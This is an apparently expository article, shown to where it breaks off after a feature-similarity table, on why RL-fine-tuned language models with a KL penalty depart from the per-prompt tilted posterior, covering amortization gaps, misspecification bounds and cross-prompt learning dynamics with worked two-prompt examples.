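# How parameter sharing makes RL-trained language models depart from the exact tilted posterior

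## The exact optimum, defined one prompt at a time

A large language model is a neural network that gives a probability to each possible next piece of text and so, piece by piece, to each possible answer. Developers pretrain the network on a large body of text, then fine-tune it to answer the way they want. Much of this fine-tuning is reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, a scoring rule grades them, and an optimizer changes the network's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. A common version adds a penalty that keeps the trained model close to the model it started from.

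With that penalty, the training problem has an exact solution for each prompt taken alone, which is the original model's distribution over answers, reweighted by the exponential of each answer's score. Some researchers read this solution as Bayesian conditioning, with the original model as the prior. A real language model can depart from it because the same network answers every prompt, so an update made for one prompt also changes the answers to others.

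### The objective

A prompt, x, is the text the model receives, and y is a complete answer to it. A policy, π(y|x), is the language model seen as a probability distribution over answers to each prompt. The reference policy, π_ref, is the model before reinforcement learning, though it need not be the raw pretrained network. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes a pipeline in which the reference model has already gone through supervised fine-tuning on good answers.

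The reward r(x,y) is a numerical score for answer y to prompt x. It may come from a second model fitted to human judgments of which of two answers is better, or from an automatic check, such as whether the final line of a calculation is correct. The mathematics is the same in both cases.

The KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler) measures how far one probability distribution lies from another:

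KL(p || q) = Σ_y p(y) log( p(y) / q(y) )

It is zero only when p and q are equal. It is infinite if p gives some probability to an answer that has zero probability under q. The order of p and q matters.

Training then seeks the policy that maximizes the following quantity, where D is the distribution of training prompts and E stands for an average:

J(π) = E_{x∼D} [ E_{y∼π(·|x)} r(x,y) − β KL( π(·|x) || π_ref(·|x) ) ]

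The objective is the average reward of the policy's answers to a prompt, minus β times the policy's distance from the reference policy, averaged over prompts. The positive number β sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from the reference, so with a small β, the reward reshapes the answers strongly. Rafailov and colleagues explain that the penalty is there to keep the model near the kind of text on which a learned reward is accurate and to preserve variety in the answers.

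### One separate problem for each prompt

Suppose for now that the policy can be any function of the prompt. Such a policy is like a table with one row per prompt, where each row lists the probabilities of all answers and can be chosen independently of the others. J is a weighted average of row scores, each of which depends on only one row, so choosing the best row for each prompt maximizes J.

*Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (Matrenok, Menet and colleagues, 2026) applies this property to training that rewards a model for solving a problem at least once in k attempts. For rewards of 0 or 1, the paper proves that this training has the same optimum as ordinary training with a separate β for each prompt, larger on prompts where the model already succeeds often. The proof works because changing β on one prompt does not change the best row for any other prompt.

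To find the best row, fix a prompt x. Its score is

J_x(π) = Σ_y π(y|x) [ r(x,y) − β log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) ]

The reward can move inside the logarithm, since r equals β log exp(r/β):

J_x(π) = −β Σ_y π(y|x) log[ π(y|x) / ( π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β) ) ]

This is almost a KL divergence. The obstacle is that the expression in the denominator does not sum to one over the answers. Call its sum Z(x):

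Z(x) = Σ_y π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β)

Dividing by Z(x) gives a proper probability distribution:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

Substituting it back leaves

J_x(π) = β log Z(x) − β KL( π(·|x) || π*(·|x) )

The first term does not depend on the policy. The second is never positive, and it is zero only when π(·|x) equals π*(·|x). So π*, called the tilted posterior, is the only optimum on this prompt, and its score is β log Z(x). Rafailov and colleagues derive the tilted posterior this way. Fan (2026), in *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens*, reaches the same formula with a Lagrange multiplier for the constraint that probabilities sum to one, and gets uniqueness from the strict concavity of the objective.

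The formula is easier to read when it compares two answers to the same prompt, because Z(x) cancels:

log( π*(y₁|x) / π*(y₂|x) ) = log( π_ref(y₁|x) / π_ref(y₂|x) ) + ( r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂) ) / β

Training adds the difference in reward between two responses, divided by β, to their log-odds under the reference model. Rafailov and colleagues prove in a lemma that the optimal policy doesn't change if we add to the reward an amount that depends only on the prompt.

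Any answer with zero probability under π_ref also has zero probability under the optimum, whatever its reward. If all rewards on a prompt lie between −B and B, the optimum changes each answer's probability by at most a factor of exp(2B/β). *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (2026) includes this bound in its treatment of the same formula.

### What a departure costs

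Averaging the last expression for J_x over the training prompts gives an identity for the shortfall of any policy:

J(π*) − J(π) = β E_{x∼D} KL( π(·|x) || π*(·|x) )

Every policy, including any that a neural network can represent, falls short of the best score by exactly β times its average divergence from the tilted posteriors. *Sharp Sample Complexity of KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, 2026) states a more general version for tasks with many steps, where the divergence is measured over whole sequences of states and actions. A single prompt with a single answer is the one-step case.

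Because the identity averages over prompts, a model can score close to the optimum and still be far from the tilted posterior on a prompt that rarely occurs in training. A shortfall of ε in the objective corresponds to an average divergence of ε/β, so when β is small, the divergence can be fairly large even if the score is nearly optimal.

### The Bayesian reading

Bayes' rule multiplies a prior distribution by the likelihood of some evidence, then rescales the result to sum to one. The tilted posterior has the same form, with π_ref in place of the prior and exp(r/β) in place of the likelihood. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) bases its argument on this correspondence.

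Korbak and colleagues started from the problem that, without a KL penalty, the optimal policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring text, or on several if they tie. This happens even with a perfect reward and perfect exploration. They called it distribution collapse and cited earlier experiments, from translation to code generation, in which maximizing reward had made models less fluent and less varied. In their account, the KL penalty both restrains the optimizer and turns the problem into one of matching a target distribution.

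To make the inference explicit, they introduced a yes-or-no "optimality variable", O. They assumed that rewards are never positive, set β to 1, and defined the probability of O = 1 given a text as the exponential of its reward. For instance, if the reward is the log-probability that a text is inoffensive, then O = 1 means that the text is inoffensive. Conditioning the pretrained model on O = 1 by Bayes' rule gives the tilted posterior.

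The word "variational" refers to how training approaches this posterior. Variational inference is a standard way to approximate a posterior that can't be computed exactly, by searching a family of manageable distributions for the one with the smallest KL divergence to the posterior. The gap identity shows that KL-penalized reinforcement learning does the same, since raising J is equivalent to lowering the average divergence from π*. Korbak and colleagues also showed that J, again with β = 1, is a lower bound on the log-probability that O = 1, with equality exactly when the policy equals the posterior.

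The idea has an older source in control theory. *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* (Levine, 2018) set out a framework in which a form of reinforcement learning is exact inference when actions have certain outcomes, and variational inference when outcomes are random. Writing an answer has certain outcomes, because each chosen word is added to the text so far. Outcomes become random if the model queries a search engine partway through. Literal conditioning on success would then also raise the probability of helpful search results above its true value, as Liu's discussion of random outcomes implies. The KL-regularized optimum avoids this by leaving the environment's behavior as it is.

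What counts as the evidence is less clear than the formula suggests, because nobody observes O. In his later doctoral thesis, *Aligning language models with human preferences*, Korbak (2024) reworded the evidence as the assumption that the policy optimally trades off fit to the prior against reward. Fan calls exp(r/β) a pseudo-likelihood and the result a generalized Bayes update, which seems the safer description. It is still disputed how much calling the update Bayesian explains beyond the formula.

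The reading is still useful because Korbak and colleagues separate modelling, which is choosing a target distribution, from inference, which is approximating it. A developer can fail at modelling by choosing a reward that does not capture what people want, or at inference by training a model that does not match the target the reward defines. Cross-prompt effects, in which training on one prompt changes the answers to another, are failures of inference. Korbak and colleagues allow for such failures, noting that the posterior may lie outside the set of distributions that a parametric language model can represent. However, their derivation treats the model as one distribution over whole texts, with no prompts, so it does not address how prompts affect one another.

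### An example with two prompts

Take two prompts, A and B, each with two possible answers. The reference model gives each answer a probability of one half, and β is 0.5. On prompt A the first answer earns a reward of 1 and the second earns 0. On prompt B both answers earn 1.

| Prompt | Answer | Reference probability | Reward | exp(r/β) | Tilted posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | first | 0.50 | 1 | 7.39 | 0.88 |
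| A | second | 0.50 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.12 |
| B | first | 0.50 | 1 | 7.39 | 0.50 |
| B | second | 0.50 | 1 | 7.39 | 0.50 |

On prompt A, half of 7.39 is 3.69 and half of 1 is 0.50. Their sum, Z, is 4.19, so the favored answer has probability 3.69 / 4.19, or 0.88. On prompt B, both answers earn the highest reward available, so the same factor multiplies both and cancels when the probabilities are rescaled, leaving them unchanged.

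The optimal probability of the favored answer on A is 0.88 because raising it further would increase the penalty more than the reward. At the optimum, the average reward is 0.88 and the penalty is 0.16, for a score of 0.72. A policy that always gave the favored answer would get a reward of 1 and a penalty of 0.35, for a score of 0.65. The reference policy scores 0.50. With β at 5, the favored answer's probability would rise only to 0.55, and with β at 0.1 it would exceed 0.9999.

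Bayes' rule gives the same result. Subtracting 1 from both rewards on prompt A makes them 0 and −1 without changing the optimum. The likelihood of O = 1 is then exp(0) = 1 for the first answer and exp(−2) = 0.135 for the second, so a 50/50 prior becomes an 88/12 posterior. On prompt B, O = 1 is equally likely under both answers, so the posterior equals the prior.

The gap identity also gives the loss from any change in the policy's answers to prompt B. If those answers drifted to 70/30, as they might in a network that shares weights between the two prompts, the reward would stay at 1 but the penalty would rise from zero to 0.04, so the objective on prompt B would fall by 0.04.

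### Two predictions

A trained prompt is one that occurs in the fine-tuning data, and any other prompt is untrained. The per-prompt account is the view that, on every prompt, a trained model behaves like that prompt's tilted posterior. The exact solution gives a definite prediction for one class of trained prompts and none for untrained prompts, but experiments can examine the model's behavior on both.

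On a trained prompt where all answers earn the same reward, the optimal policy gives each answer the same probability as the reference model does, so any lasting change is a departure from the optimum. This holds only when the training objective includes the KL penalty (β > 0). Mittal, Gagnon and Lajoie (2026) note in *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* that pure reward maximization, with β = 0, is now common for tasks with checkable answers, although other large training efforts keep the KL term. At β = 0, every distribution over the answers to such a prompt is equally good, so drift does not lower the objective.

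The objective imposes no condition on untrained prompts, with or without the penalty, because their weight in the average is zero. A policy that matched the tilted posterior on every training prompt and produced nonsense everywhere else would still maximize J. Rafailov and colleagues derive their final equality only for x in D. The per-prompt account also applies the formula to prompts that training never touched, which is an assumption about how networks generalize and needs separate evidence.

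A trained model can also miss the tilted posterior for reasons unrelated to other prompts. Fan points out that widely used training algorithms optimize surrogates of J and aren't guaranteed to reach J's maximum. Training may also stop early. To attribute a change on prompt B to training on prompt A, an experiment therefore has to compare runs with and without A, or otherwise isolate A's influence.

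The whole derivation assumes the table with free rows, which Rafailov and colleagues call a "general non-parametric policy class", but a language model has no such rows. Korbak, Elsahar and colleagues (2021), in *Controlling Conditional Language Models without Catastrophic Forgetting*, fine-tuned models to translate, summarize and write code under constraints. Each source document or function signature had its own target distribution, and the researchers trained a single network to fit this potentially infinite collection of targets on average. Their targets came from yes-or-no constraints instead of graded rewards, and they measured the divergence in the opposite direction, but in reinforcement learning, too, each prompt has its own optimum and one set of weights must fit them all.

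## The gap between one network and many separate targets

Statisticians faced the problem of fitting many targets with one network before reinforcement learning became a common way to train language models. A Bayesian model often has a separate posterior for each data point, and the older way to approximate these posteriors is to run a separate optimization for each. Amortized inference instead trains one neural network that takes a data point as input and outputs an approximate posterior. Training the network takes a lot of computation, but afterward no point needs its own optimization. Kim, Wiseman and Rush (2018), in *A Tutorial on Deep Latent Variable Models of Natural Language*, point out that this faster method is also more restrictive, because it can only use posteriors that the network can produce from its input.

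### Two gaps in image models

The best-studied case is the variational autoencoder, a model whose decoder network generates an image x from a short hidden code z. Its encoder network takes an image and outputs a distribution q(z|x) over the codes that could have produced it. The exact posterior p(z|x) takes too much computation to calculate. The simplest version approximates it with a Gaussian whose coordinates are independent, so the encoder outputs only a mean and a variance for each coordinate.

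Cremer, Li and Duvenaud (2018), in *Inference Suboptimality in Variational Autoencoders*, divided the encoder's error into two parts. Let q* be the best distribution from the same family when it has only one image to fit. Then

KL(q || p) = KL(q* || p) + [ KL(q || p) − KL(q* || p) ]

KL(q* || p) is the approximation gap, the distance from the target to the best distribution the family can express for one data point taken alone. The term in square brackets is the amortization gap, the additional loss from using one set of parameters for all data points.

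To measure the two gaps, the researchers trained autoencoders on three sets of images. They then took 1,000 training images (100 for the set that needed the most computation) and, without the encoder, fitted the means and variances to each image separately until the fit stopped improving. They repeated the experiment with a more flexible family of distributions. The results are in nats, the unit of KL divergence with natural logarithms.

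| Images | Family | Approximation gap | Amortization gap | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | Gaussian | 1.43 | 1.34 | 2.77 |
| MNIST | flexible | 1.44 | 1.41 | 2.85 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | Gaussian | 3.06 | 4.22 | 7.28 |
| Fashion-MNIST | flexible | 1.69 | 4.66 | 6.35 |
| 3-bit CIFAR (simplified color photographs) | Gaussian | 14.75 | 37.47 | 52.22 |
| 3-bit CIFAR | flexible | 1.60 | 42.12 | 43.72 |

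The two gaps are about equal on the digits. On the photographs, amortization accounts for 72% of the error with the Gaussian family and 96% with the flexible one. The amortization gap also depends on the encoder's size. Widening the encoder's layers from 200 to 500 units cut the Gaussian amortization gap on Fashion-MNIST from 4.22 to 3.09. In a separate test on digits, an encoder with no hidden layers had an amortization gap of 43.22 and an approximation gap of 1.91.

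The proportions may not carry over to reinforcement learning. Cremer and colleagues found that the decoder adapts during training so that the chosen family can match its true posteriors more closely, which shrinks the approximation gap. A language model's targets cannot adapt this way while the reference policy and the reward stay fixed.

### Four causes of departure

Marino, Piché and colleagues (2020), in *Iterative Amortized Policy Optimization*, applied the idea to reinforcement learning. They observed that a policy network trained with a KL penalty is an amortized optimizer, since it maps each situation to a distribution over actions instead of optimizing a separate distribution for each one. In their experiments with simulated robots, the network's proposed action in one state of a hopping robot was far from the best one, although the difference in the objective was fairly small. They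 reported that such errors had only a minor effect on measured performance and did more harm by keeping the robot from exploring good actions.

For a language model, the prompt takes the place of the image and the answer takes the place of the code. The tilted posterior is the target. Let J_x(θ) be the score on prompt x of a network with weights θ, and J_x* the score of that prompt's tilted posterior. The total shortfall of a trained network then splits into three terms, none of which can be negative:

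- approximation gap: E_x[ J_x* ] − E_x[ max_θ' J_x(θ') ]
- amortization gap: E_x[ max_θ' J_x(θ') ] − max_θ' E_x[ J_x(θ') ]
- unfinished optimization: max_θ' E_x[ J_x(θ') ] − E_x[ J_x(θ) ]

If developers could train a separate copy of the network for every prompt, the best average score they could reach would be E_x[ max_θ' J_x(θ') ]. With one copy for all prompts, the best average score is max_θ' E_x[ J_x(θ') ]. The amortization gap is the first score minus the second.

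*Inference Suboptimality* measured the amortization gap using trained encoders, so its measurement also includes any error left by incomplete optimization. *Amortized Inference Regularization* (Shu, Bui and colleagues, 2018) defined the gap for the best possible encoder, and the list above uses that definition. Longer training can remove the error from incomplete optimization, but not the gap that remains with the best possible encoder.

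Perfect optimization would find the policy that fits the targets most closely on average, among the policies the network can express. This follows from the gap identity, and *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (2026) states it for a single prompt and any restricted set of policies. Korbak's thesis writes the posterior itself as the maximizer of the objective over the network's parameters, which is correct only if one setting of the weights matches every target at once.

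Theory gives little assurance that the optimizer reaches the best fit. *Gibbs-Gap Policy Optimization for Off-Policy RL with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) proves a lower bound on the reward of a policy trained in several rounds. The bound subtracts an error term that covers both what the policy class cannot represent and how far the optimizer stops from the best fit. It holds for any optimizer that reaches a stated accuracy, but the paper does not prove that AdamW, the optimizer it uses, reaches that accuracy.

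The fourth cause is absence from the training data. It appears nowhere in the list, because untrained prompts have no weight in the objective.

### One logit for two prompts

The two-prompt example, with β = 0.5, illustrates these causes. The first answer's target probability is 0.88 on prompt A, where only that answer earns a reward of 1, and 0.50 on prompt B, where both answers do.

Now suppose the network has only one adjustable number, s, the log-odds of the first answer against the second, and uses it for both prompts. The first answer then has probability p = 1/(1 + exp(−s)) on each prompt. The target on A corresponds to s = 2, because the reward difference of 1 divided by β is 2, and the target on B corresponds to s = 0. The network can reach either target when it trains on that prompt alone, so the approximation gap is zero on both.

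Training on both prompts equally gives a different result. Let K(p) be the divergence of (p, 1−p) from the reference probabilities (½, ½), which equals log 2 + p log p + (1−p) log(1−p). The objective is

J(p) = ½ [ p − βK(p) ] + ½ [ 1 − βK(p) ] = (p + 1)/2 − βK(p)

The derivative of K(p) is log(p/(1−p)), which is s. Setting the derivative of J to zero gives ½ − βs = 0, so s = 1/(2β) = 1. The network's only parameter is then at its best setting, but the resulting p = 0.73 matches neither target.

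| Prompt | Target | Joint optimum | KL to target | Loss in score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.88 | 0.73 | 0.083 | 0.041 |
| B | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.111 | 0.055 |
| Average | | | 0.097 | 0.048 |

The two exact targets would score 0.858 on average, and the joint optimum scores 0.810. The difference of 0.048 is entirely amortization gap, and it equals β times the average divergence of 0.097, as the gap identity requires.

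The optimal log-odds, 1, is the average of the two targets' log-odds, 2 and 0. Shu and colleagues prove a general version of this for encoders trained on noisy inputs. If all the targets belong to the same exponential family (Gaussians are one such family, and distributions over a finite list of answers are another), the best smoothed encoder outputs a weighted average of the targets' natural parameters. With two possible answers, the natural parameter is the log-odds. If training had instead minimized the KL divergence from the targets to the policy, the optimal probability would have been the average of the targets' probabilities, 0.69.

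Each prompt's weight in the average is its share of the training data. If A makes up nine tenths of the data, s rises to 1.8, and the first answer on B has probability 0.86. If B is absent, s is 2, and the first answer has probability 0.88 on both prompts. Training then reaches the exact optimum for A, the only prompt in the data. On B, the answers have moved from 50/50 to 88/12 although both have the same reward. The penalty for that move would have been 0.16, but it is never applied because B is not in the data.

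A slightly larger network, with a second number c that it adds to the log-odds on A only, can reach both targets with s = 0 and c = 2, so the amortization gap disappears. If training covers both prompts and takes small gradient steps from zero, it ends at this solution. Early on, the reward on A raises s and c together, so the probability of the first answer on B rises to about 0.62 before the penalty brings it back to 0.50. Stopping early would leave B off target because optimization was unfinished.

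If training omits B, no update corrects the network's answers on B. Every pair with s + c = 2 is optimal on A, but s and c always receive equal updates, so training ends with both at 1. The network then matches the target on A but gives the first answer on B a probability of 0.73, even though another optimal pair would have left B unchanged.

### Theory for a class that misses the truth

A model class is misspecified if it does not contain the truth, and many guarantees for KL-penalized reinforcement learning rule this out. In *Logarithmic Regret for Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning*, Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2025) assume that the true reward function belongs to the class the learner chooses from. They measure regret, the learner's total shortfall from the tilted posterior's score over T rounds of answering. They prove that an algorithm can limit regret to logarithmic growth in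 T, so the average shortfall per round goes to zero.

Hong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification*, drop that assumption and measure how badly the class misses:

ζ² = min over R in the class of [ max over x and y of ( R(x,y) − r(x,y) )² ]

In words, ζ is the largest error that the best reward function in the class makes on any answer to any prompt. In each round their learner fits a reward function to past rewards by least squares and adds a bonus for uncertainty and for ζ. It then answers with the tilted posterior that this estimated reward defines, also called a Gibbs policy. With probability at least 1 − δ,

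regret = O( (1/β) [ d log(NT/δ) + Tζ² ] )

Here N is the number of reward functions in the class, and d measures how often a learner's predictions can fail on new prompts and answers after it has seen the earlier ones. As the number of rounds grows, the logarithmic part of the lost score per round shrinks toward zero, leaving a floor of order ζ²/β. By the gap identity, this floor corresponds to an average divergence of order ζ²/β² from the tilted posteriors. Halving β therefore doubles the floor on lost score and quadruples the floor on divergence.

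The shared-logit example fits this scheme. Lowering both rewards on B from 1 to 0.5 leaves B's target unchanged. The best reward function that ignores the prompt then assigns 0.75 to the first answer and 0.25 to the second. It is off by 0.25 in all four cases, so ζ is 0.25. The Gibbs policy for these rewards has log-odds of 0.5/0.5 = 1, which matches the joint optimum found above. The floor ζ²/β is 0.125, and the actual loss is 0.048. The bound omits a constant factor, so these two values are comparable only in order of magnitude.

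The theorem covers much less than the training of a language model. It restricts the class of reward functions but lets the learner sample exactly from the Gibbs policy of any function in that class, a policy that a language model's training may fail to reach. It also assumes that a subroutine solves the least-squares problem exactly, which excludes gradient training, and that ζ is known, though Hong and colleagues sketch a way to search for it. Because ζ is a maximum over all prompts, the theorem also assumes, rather than proves, that the error is limited on prompts the learner never sees.

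*Frustratingly Simple Black-Box Adaptation of Language Models via Logit Bias* (2026) gives a bound for a case closer to a shared parameter in a real model, in which one fixed vector of offsets is added to the model's next-token scores. Suppose that at every point of every possible answer, the offsets needed to match the tilted posterior lie within a distance ε of the fixed vector, ignoring constants added to all scores. Then the adapted model's divergence from the tilted posterior is at most Lε²/4, where L is the length of the answer in tokens. For the shared logit, the bound is 0.125 on each prompt, and the true divergences are 0.083 and 0.111.

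*Reinforcement Learning for Hierarchical Reasoning Rewards* (2026) studies theoretically how fast transformers, the type of network behind current language models, can learn under the KL-penalized objective. But its prompts are arbitrary labels, its answers are infinite strings of zeros and ones, and its reference policy picks each digit at random. This setting leaves out the similarities in content and wording between real prompts.

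### Whether large networks close the gap

One objection is that the shared logit exaggerates the problem. A language model with billions of weights is more like the network with two numbers, since it has enough capacity to treat each training prompt separately. Its amortization gap on trained prompts may then be close to zero, and most of the lasting departure would be on untrained prompts. The smaller gaps of the larger encoders support the claim about trained prompts.

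Extra capacity can bring a network closer to its targets on the training data while making it worse on other data, and results on held-out images support this. Cremer and colleagues found that encoders overfit more than decoders. On unseen clothing images, a model with a larger encoder and a model with a more flexible family of distributions fit the data about equally well, but the larger encoder's posteriors were clearly worse. Shu and colleagues made encoders smoother by adding noise to their inputs during training. On test images, the total gap fell from 8.54 to 6.34 for digits and from 28.90 to 23.40 for silhouettes, but rose from 12.03 to 12.56 for handwritten characters from many alphabets.

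The objection is probably right about what a large network can represent, but real training runs may fall well short of that. Zhang and Zhang trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on mathematics problems. The reward was 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise, and β was 0.01. At that β, the tilted posterior multiplies the odds of a correct answer by exp(100), about 10⁴³, so it would be correct almost every time on any problem that the original model solves even occasionally.

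On five benchmarks, the original model found at least one correct answer in 32 attempts on 62.68% of the problems. If the per-prompt account held for these problems, the trained model would answer at least that share correctly in a single attempt. With a fixed reference policy, the common algorithm GRPO reached 42.64%, and Zhang and Zhang's new method reached 32.96%. Both are far below what the account predicts for these untrained prompts, although the scores alone do not show how much of the gap comes from unfinished optimization.

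A second comparison suggests that optimization plays a part. When Zhang and Zhang replaced the reference policy with the current model every 160 updates, their method's score rose from 32.96% in a single run to an average of 46.58% over three runs. They show that if each round reached its target exactly, T rounds would be equivalent to one round with β divided by T. But a smaller β hardly changes the target here, because at β = 0.01 the target is already very close to the original model's distribution over correct answers. The gain of almost 14 points must therefore come from how training proceeds rather than from a better target.

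### Distances from the exact target

The most direct test is to compare the trained model with samples from the tilted posterior. Rejection sampling can produce these samples. It draws an answer from the reference policy and keeps it with probability exp((r − r_max)/β), where r_max is an upper limit on the reward. The answers it keeps follow the tilted posterior exactly, but if high rewards are rare, this can take hundreds of thousands of draws.

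Sequential Monte Carlo is an alternative that needs less compute. It extends many partial answers in parallel, one token at a time, and regularly replaces the unpromising ones with copies of the promising ones. The resulting samples approximate the posterior more closely as the number of partial answers grows. *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (2024) shows how to use this method to compute upper and lower bounds on log Z, the log of the tilted posterior's normalizing constant. Given log Z, the divergence between a trained model and its target can be estimated from the model's own samples.

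The paper reports such divergences for small models. In one task, the researchers trained a model with 33 million parameters to continue a single story opening, with a target that favored toxic text. After training with the standard algorithm, PPO, the divergence was 0.98 from the policy to the target and 1.32 from the target to the policy. In another task, they trained GPT-2 Medium to continue the words "I bought this" as a one-star review, and the divergences after PPO were 1.04 and 0.87, in the same order. Each run had one prompt and one target, so other prompts cannot explain these divergences. They must come from the approximation gap or from unfinished optimization.

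In a third task, one network had to approximate many targets. It wrote 15 tokens that should lead into a given continuation of 10 tokens, and each continuation defined its own posterior. Averaged over 2,000 continuations, PPO's divergence from policy to target was 19.37. DPG, an algorithm that trains on samples from the target, reached 13.27. A large amortization gap would produce this jump from about 1, but the task is also harder, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of amortization. Fitting a separate network to each of several continuations would isolate it.

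No comparable measurement seems to exist for a large model trained by reinforcement learning on many prompts. Zhang and Zhang's work suggests a partial substitute, which is to compare the adjusted reward r(x,y) − β log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) across answers to the same prompt. It is the same for every answer only if the policy is the tilted posterior. For the shared logit at 0.73, the adjusted rewards on A are 0.81 for the first answer and 0.31 for the second. At the exact target both are 0.72. The comparison needs only the rewards and the two models' probabilities for a handful of sampled answers, which don't have to come from the target.

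With right-or-wrong rewards and a small β, even exact sampling is practical, because it amounts to sampling from the reference model until an answer is correct. If the reference model solves a problem one time in twenty, each exact sample takes about twenty attempts.

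## How an update on one prompt changes the answers to another

In the network with two adjustable numbers, training on prompt A alone moved the answers on prompt B from 50/50 to 73/27. The size of the shift depends on how much the two prompts rely on the same weights. *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (Ren and Sutherland, 2024) gives a formula for this shift that applies to any network trained in small gradient steps.

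### One gradient step

Suppose first that an answer is a single choice among V options. For a prompt x, the network computes a vector z(x) of V scores, called logits. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by exponentiating each score and dividing by the sum of the exponentials.

A gradient step on x changes the weights θ by

Δθ = −η ∇_θ L(x)

where L is the loss on that prompt and η is the learning rate. The loss depends on the weights only through the logits at x, so the chain rule gives

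∇_θ L(x) = ( ∂z(x)/∂θ )ᵀ G(x), with G(x) = ∂L/∂z(x)

Now take another prompt, x'. To first order, its logits change by the derivative of z(x') times the change in the weights:

Δz(x') ≈ −η ( ∂z(x')/∂θ ) ( ∂z(x)/∂θ )ᵀ G(x)

The product of the two derivative matrices is the tangent kernel, K(x',x). A last derivative, from logits to log-probabilities, completes the formula:

Δ log π(·|x') = −η A(x') K(x',x) G(x) + terms of order η²

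with A(x') = I − 1π(·|x')ᵀ, where I is the identity matrix and 1 is a column of ones.

G(x) is the gradient of the loss with respect to the training example's logits. In supervised training with the usual cross-entropy loss, it equals the model's current probabilities minus a vector with 1 for the correct option and 0 for the rest. A gradient descent step therefore raises the correct logit and lowers the others, and G(x) shrinks as the model learns the answer.

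The matrix K(x',x) determines how much an update on prompt x changes the logits at prompt x'. Each entry is the inner product of two gradients, one for a logit at x' and one for a logit at x. An entry is large when the same weights move both logits in the same direction. When an entry is negative, raising one logit lowers the other.

A(x') subtracts the average logit change, weighted by the current probabilities, from each logit change. If all the logits at x' rise by the same amount, the answer probabilities don't change.

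Ren and Sutherland illustrate the formula with a small image classifier trained on handwritten digits. A training step on an image of a 4 raises the probability the network assigns to "4" for other images of 4s. It also raises that probability for images of 9s, which the network treats as similar, and hardly changes it for images the network treats as different. Over many steps these effects add up, and the network assigns images of 4s a noticeable probability of being 9s.

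For a language model, the full formula sums the effects of every token in the training answer. The kernel compares the prompt plus the answer so far for both examples, so two answers can influence each other through their wording as well as their prompts. Ren and Sutherland propose this as an explanation for some hallucinations, in which a model answers one question with phrases or facts it learned from the answer to another.

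### The push in reinforcement learning

For reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, the loss is −J_x, the negative of the prompt's score. Differentiating it with respect to the logit of answer y gives

−G_y(x) = π(y|x) [ a(x,y) − ā(x) ]

Here a(x,y) is the adjusted reward, r(x,y) − β log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ), and ā(x) is its average over the policy's answers. Training on x raises the probability of answers whose adjusted reward is above average, until the policy reaches the tilted posterior.

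When all answers to a training prompt earn the same reward, that prompt's gradient is zero until updates on other prompts change the model's answer probabilities. The gradient then pulls those probabilities back toward the reference policy.

In the two-number network, the log-odds of the first answer are s + c on prompt A and s on prompt B, so their gradients with respect to (s, c) are (1, 1) and (1, 0). In terms of log-odds, the kernel is a single number for each pair of prompts, 2 for A with itself and 1 for A with B. At the start, with both answers at one half, the push on A's log-odds is 0.25. With a learning rate of 0.1, one step on A raises the log-odds by 0.05 on A and by 0.025 on B, and the probability of the first answer on B rises from 0.500 to 0.506. B's log-odds move half as far as A's at every step, which produces the shift to 73/27.

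### A table has no cross term

In the table that gives each prompt its own row, each row has its own logits as parameters. Changing the row for x does not change z(x') for a different prompt x', so the gradients of z(x) and z(x') share no nonzero coordinates and K(x',x) = 0. Only updates on a trained prompt therefore change its distribution, which settles at that prompt's tilted posterior, as the per-prompt account predicts.

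The table does not update untrained prompts, so they stay at the reference policy even if the reward would strongly favor one of their answers. A model can reach the tilted posterior on an untrained prompt only if the kernel carries over the right preferences, in the right amounts, from other prompts. The per-prompt account therefore holds on untrained prompts only through the same kind of cross-prompt effects that cause error on trained ones.

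### Shared features and rising confidence

Tomihari (2026), in *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models*, writes the formula for reinforcement learning on N prompts. Let h' be any point at which the model is about to write a token, given the prompt and the answer so far. One update changes the log-probabilities there by approximately

(η/N) Σ_i E[ r̂(x_i,y_i) Σ_h A(h') K(h',h) d(h) ]

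The inner sum runs over the points h of a sampled answer y_i. The vector d(h) is 1 for the token that the model sampled and 0 for all others, minus the current probabilities. The factor r̂ is the reward minus the KL penalty, which must be counted separately for each answer as β log(π/π_ref). (The paper's definition subtracts the KL divergence of the whole distribution, which is the same for every answer to a prompt and would cancel out of the average.)

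The last layer of a language model multiplies a feature vector φ(h) by a matrix W to produce the logits. Tomihari uses this structure to split the kernel in two:

K(h',h) = ⟨φ(h'), φ(h)⟩ I + W ( ∂φ(h')/∂θ ) ( ∂φ(h)/∂θ )ᵀ Wᵀ

The first term, the representation component, comes from updating W. It is a number times the identity matrix, so it carries a push on one token at h over to the same token at h', scaled by the similarity of their features. The second term, the gradient component, comes from updating the layers that compute the features, and it can turn a push on one token into a push on a different one.

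To see how similar features are in practice, Tomihari compared the feature vectors of 500 prompts from UltraFeedback, a public dataset, in two models after supervised fine-tuning.

| Model | Mean cosine similarity | Standard deviation | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.606 | 0.085 | 0.247 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.656 | 0.324 | 0.042 |

In these models, even the least similar pair of prompts had a positive similarity, whereas random vectors with thousands of coordinates would have similarities close to zero.

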